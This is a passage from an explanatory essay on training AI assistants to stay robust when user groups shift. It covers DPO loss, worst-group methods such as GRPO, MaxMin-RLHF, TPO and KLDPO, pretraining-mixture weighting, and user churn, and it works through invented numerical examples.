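where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the model before preference training, and β is a scaling factor. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. At the start the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.127, and a margin of −2 raises it to 2.127.

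This loss measures agreement with the raters in the dataset. A domain's λ is its share of future use, which depends on whether the developer counts people or messages. Adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of the messages from adults, according to the Harvard report. If 20% of users each send three times as many messages as each other user, they send 43% of all messages. A developer who weights by messages therefore protects against a different set of populations than one who weights by people.

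### A case with three groups

Suppose an assistant has three user groups and the developer has two candidate models. All the numbers in this case are invented.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Loss on group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Groups 1, 2 and 3 currently make up 70%, 25% and 5% of users. The developer expects group 3 to grow but is sure that group 1 will keep at least 40% and that group 2 will have between 20% and 35%. Both models do worst on group 3 and next worst on group 2, so the same mixture is worst for both.

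| Assumption about group 3 | Worst mixture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5%, others unchanged | 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.258 | 0.310 |
| At most 20% | 45 / 35 / 20 | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| At most 40% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.390 | 0.376 |
| Full simplex, no limits on any group | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.600 | 0.480 |

Model A is the better choice if group 3 cannot exceed 20%, and model B is better if it may reach 40%. The choice switches from A to B at a limit of about 29%. The right limit can't be determined from the models' losses, so people who disagree about the forecast may also disagree about which model to use.

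A Bayesian would ask how likely the growth is. Model A's loss is 0.0525 lower at the current shares, and model B's is 0.014 lower at 40/20/40. If these were the only two possible mixtures, B would have the lower expected loss only if 40/20/40 had a probability above 79%. A company that hosts its assistant can instead keep model A, track each group's share of users, and switch to B when group 3 passes about 31% (with group 2 still at 25%).

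### Preference training for the worst group

Two papers from 2024 brought the worst-group objective to preference training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (GRPO), by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, computes a separate DPO loss on each group's comparisons and trains against the worst-case weighting of these losses. It increases the weights of high-loss groups multiplicatively, as in AgnosticFedAvg. The method requires a group label for each comparison.

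*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues) does not need those labels. It alternates between assigning raters to groups and fitting a reward model, which scores answers, to each group's choices. It then trains the assistant to maximize the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. In the paper's experiments, the average win rate rose by more than 16%, and the win rate for minority groups by more than 33%, compared with training on a single reward model.

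The most detailed recent test of the group-weighting idea is less encouraging. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, proposed a method with protection at three levels:

- At the group level, the adversary can move the group shares within a set distance of the training shares.
- At the prompt level, it can slightly alter the numerical representation of each prompt.
- At the preference level, it can flip a fraction ρ of the preference labels.

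The last of these limits how far the model widens the margin. Widening it always lowers the ordinary DPO loss, but when a fraction ρ of labels may be wrong, the best margin is $\ln((1-\rho)/\rho)$. This is 4.60 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.20 for ρ = 0.1, so greater doubt about the labels makes the model less extreme.

The method includes GRPO as a special case when only the group level is switched on. Jian and Yang trained small models on data in which six groups had shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and tested them with equal shares. They ran the group-only version on the two smallest models. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, measured as how often the model favors the answer labeled as preferred.

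| Model | DPO | Group level only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.5% | | 78.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 80.7% | | 86.9% |

Group weighting hardly helped against the shift it targets, while the full method gained between 0.1 and 6.2 points. The set-up partly explains the failure. The distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of their absolute differences, which puts equal shares 0.317 away from the training shares. The largest radius the researchers tried was 0.2, so the test population was always outside the mixture set. They also chose the radius by average accuracy on validation data with the training shares, which does not measure robustness to other shares.

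The gains of the full method are uncertain too. A group's expected accuracy does not depend on how many test examples come from it, so changing only the groups' shares of the test set should leave worst-group accuracy unchanged. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, it fell from 87.6% to 83.5% with the full method and from 86.2% to 83.4% with DPO. These drops must come from the selection of test examples or the clustering that defined the groups, and they are as large as most of the gains in the table.

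The experiment uses clusters of short social-media texts as its groups, not a real user population. A reward model produced the labels by scoring how much fear or anger each completion expressed.

### Protection against other shifts

A developer without group labels can guard against changes in the dataset as a whole. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of a method that minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within a set distance of the distribution of preference comparisons.

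KLDPO trains against the worst distribution in a KL ball. That distribution gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where ℓ is the comparison's loss and τ is a number the developer sets. With τ = 0.1, a comparison whose loss is higher by 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much. With τ = 0.005, the value used for the larger models, a difference of 0.05 multiplies the weight by about 22,000, so by this formula the few hardest comparisons get nearly all the influence.

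WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, which also allows changes to the comparisons themselves. The algorithm adds a penalty to the DPO loss instead of searching the ball. The penalty grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the data.

The KL ball covers changed group shares. In the invented case, moving from 70/25/5 to 40/20/40 gives a KL divergence of 0.563, and the full distributions have the same divergence if each group's own distribution stays fixed. But a ball of that radius also includes every population formed by keeping only 57% of the training comparisons, even the 57% with the highest losses. Some of those will have high losses only because a rater made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be over-pessimistic, since a few outliers or mislabeled examples can dominate it.

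Xu and colleagues tested their methods mainly on changed preferences. They trained GPT-2 models on labels that mostly rewarded fear and tested them on labels that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the test labels resembled the training labels and fell behind both robust methods as the two sets of labels diverged.

They also ran standard benchmarks. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, KLDPO raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, while the score for multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 at the same setting. The baseline seems to have been weak, since Jian and Yang's plain DPO, trained on different preference data, scored 75.4% on the same instruction-following test with the same model, about the same as KLDPO's best score. These benchmarks measure general ability, and a model could do well on all of them while serving one group of users badly.

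Zhu and colleagues' method, DoRA, is for training on answers that a language model wrote. A classifier estimates how closely each answer resembles the ones people preferred, and training gives more weight to comparisons with a high estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that beat the comparison answer was 75.4% with DoRA and 72.9% with DPO. The classifier is trained on the preferred answers in the existing dataset, so it cannot account for the preferences of people missing from that dataset. Jian and Yang also list Robust DPO and Dr. DPO, which guard against noisy preference data.

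| Method | Changed group shares | Needs group labels | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | None |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes | No, it infers the groups | None |
| TPO | Yes, within a radius | Yes, or clusters | Altered prompts, flipped preferences |
| KLDPO | Yes, within a radius | No | Any other reweighting of comparisons |
| WDPO | Only if a small enough change to the data | No | Small changes to the comparisons |
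| Robust DPO, Dr. DPO | No | No | Noisy preference data |
| DoRA | No | No | Answers unlike those people preferred |

### The mixture of pretraining text

An assistant acquires much of what it knows during pretraining, where the domains are sources of text such as web pages, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO in *DoReMi* to decide how much of each source to include:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
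2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Each source's loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, so a source that is simply hard to predict does not automatically gain weight.
3. Average the source weights over the proxy's training run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with those averages.

DoReMi used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to weight the 22 sources in the Pile for training a model with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on downstream tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its perplexity fell on every source, including those that received less weight.

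The absence of a trade-off fits the earlier point that domains conflict when a model is too small or cannot tell them apart. A large model can usually tell code from an encyclopedia, and the new weights mainly reduce training on text from which it has little left to learn. DoReMi therefore supports group DRO as a way to find a good fixed mixture, the use that Słowik and Bottou had in mind. It provides little evidence about shifts in users, because its groups are sources of text rather than people. An influx of users from Nigeria, for example, would change what people ask an assistant but not the share of code in its pretraining data.

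### Groups without labels

An assistant's operator often does not know which group a user belongs to. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, had to guess gender from names. The invented case assumed that someone had already measured the loss on group 3.

The operator can define domains by topic instead, but a list of topics can hide the groups that matter. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations using OpenAI's 24 categories and then let an algorithm find topics separately in each country. The algorithm found health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, all of which OpenAI's categories merge with other material. For example, "Practical Guidance" includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. If a model handled religious questions badly but symptoms well,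 its average loss on "Practical Guidance" could look acceptable, and training to reduce the loss on the worst category would not fix the problem.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for protecting groups that nobody has labeled. The developer only has to choose a minimum group size, α, such as 20% of users. The method minimizes the worst loss over a chi-square ball around the distribution of all examples. The ball's radius is $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is large enough to contain the distribution of any group of at least that size. This gives a radius of 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for one of 5%.

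A smaller ball would be enough. Because the group makes up a share α of the whole, an example can be at most 1/α times as common within the group as it is overall. The average squared ratio is therefore at most 1/α, and the divergence is at most $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 4 for a group of 20% and 19 for one of 5%. A ball of radius 4 protects against high losses on any fifth of the examples, and one of radius 19 on any twentieth, whether or not those examples correspond to a group of people. Training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives the most weight to those furthest above it, so, like KLDPO, the method is vulnerable to mislabeled data.

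### Users who disagree about the same answer

A shift in group shares is most damaging when groups prefer opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and the other 20% prefer answer 2. The average DPO loss is lowest when the margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. At that margin, the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority.

The scaling factor β magnifies the effect of the 1.39 margin, which corresponds to a four-to-one split among raters. With β = 0.1, the value in Jian and Yang's experiments, this margin multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the assistant becomes nearly certain to give answer 1.

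Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed this drift in models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on synthetic dialogues that followed the distribution of opinions in surveys from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. During DPO training, the margins grew for the most common opinions but stayed negative and fell further for the least common.

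If the two camps are separate groups and the mixture set is the full simplex, worst-case training gives a margin of 0, where both camps have a loss of 0.693. Preference training then does not change the odds between the two answers. Similarly, the agnostic model in the two-domain example gave both labels the same probability.

Yao and colleagues instead train the model to first choose an opinion, with probabilities that match the group's, and then to write an answer that fits it. In their tests this brought the model's spread of opinions closer to the population's, whereas DPO widened the gap. What it offers an individual user is less clear. If 80% of users hold opinion 1 and 20% hold opinion 2, there are three simple policies:

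| How the assistant picks an opinion | Majority user gets a match | Minority user gets a match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| In proportion to the users | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| By a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin toss is the worst-case solution. Matching the population's proportions falls between the other two, and the proportions must be updated as the population changes. If the minority grew to 40%, the assistant would need new proportions even though no individual had changed their mind. On a disputed question, an assistant could also present both opinions, which a choice between two fixed answers does not allow. If the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, the conflict disappears.

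### Users who change what they ask

The agnostic framework assumes that each domain's distribution stays fixed while the domains' shares of the population change. If the domains are countries, the rise of expressing conversations breaks this assumption. These conversations made up a few percent of the total in each of the four countries early on, and about a fifth or more in every one later. Any weighting of the early country data would have contained only a few percent, so none could have produced the later population.

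If a model has a loss of 0.25 on ordinary conversations and 0.60 on expressive ones, a country's loss rises from 0.26 to 0.32 when its expressive share rises from 3% to 20%. Training over the full simplex of countries does not protect against this increase.

If the domains are types of use, the same change is a shift in the mixture weights, which the framework can handle. But the developer then gives up protection for national groups, a trade-off like the one between a keyboard's apps and locales. The developer also has to identify each type of use in advance. In 2023, a developer might have grouped expressive conversations with other personal use, or had too few of them to measure a loss.

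The prompt-level protection in Jian and Yang's method addresses a milder form of the problem. Their test replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, a much smaller change than users asking an assistant for comfort instead of a recipe.

### Users who leave

In the agnostic game, an adversary shifts the mixture weights towards the domains where the model does badly. Real user populations tend to shift the other way, because people stop using an assistant that serves them badly. Hashimoto and colleagues modeled this by assuming that in each period, each group keeps a smaller fraction of its users the higher its loss, while new users arrive at a steady rate. They showed that repeatedly minimizing average loss can amplify an initial imbalance and can even make an initially fair model unfair. This happens because a group with high loss shrinks and supplies less of the next round's data,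 which raises its loss further.

In the invented case, this can mislead a developer even without retraining. Suppose 100 new users from each of the three groups arrive every month, and the fraction of a group that leaves each month equals the model's loss on that group. Each group's size then settles at 100 divided by its loss, where departures equal arrivals.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total users | Average loss over current users | Average loss over arrivals |
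|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 286 | 167 | 952 | 0.315 | 0.383 |
| B | 357 | 278 | 208 | 843 | 0.356 | 0.373 |

Model A has more users and a lower average loss among the people who stay, but model B has a lower average loss among everyone who tries the assistant. Part of model A's advantage comes from dissatisfied users in group 3 leaving and no longer being counted. Counting the users and retraining, as advised earlier, would therefore favor model A, and each new round of data would contain less from group 3. Agnostic training avoids this problem because the adversary's weights do not fall when people leave.

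The evidence from ChatGPT does not show such a spiral between men and women. The share of users with feminine names rose from about 20% to 52% in two and a half years, whereas it would have fallen if an early male majority had driven women away. New arrivals may have outweighed any departures, or the model may have served both groups about equally well. The published figures count current users but not people who tried the assistant and left, so they cannot rule out higher departure rates in smaller groups.

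To test their robust method, Hashimoto and colleagues had crowd workers use autocomplete systems on tweets in African American English, the minority group, and in Standard American English. The minority group was more satisfied with the robust model than with one trained to minimize average loss. This is rare direct evidence that people can notice the difference, though on a small task.

The method's guarantee still depends on the current population, because it covers only groups that make up at least a share α of the users in the data. With α at 20%, group 3 would be covered under model B, where it makes up 25% of users, but not under model A, where it makes up 17.5%. If a developer began with model A and switched to robust training later, the group would already have shrunk below the threshold.
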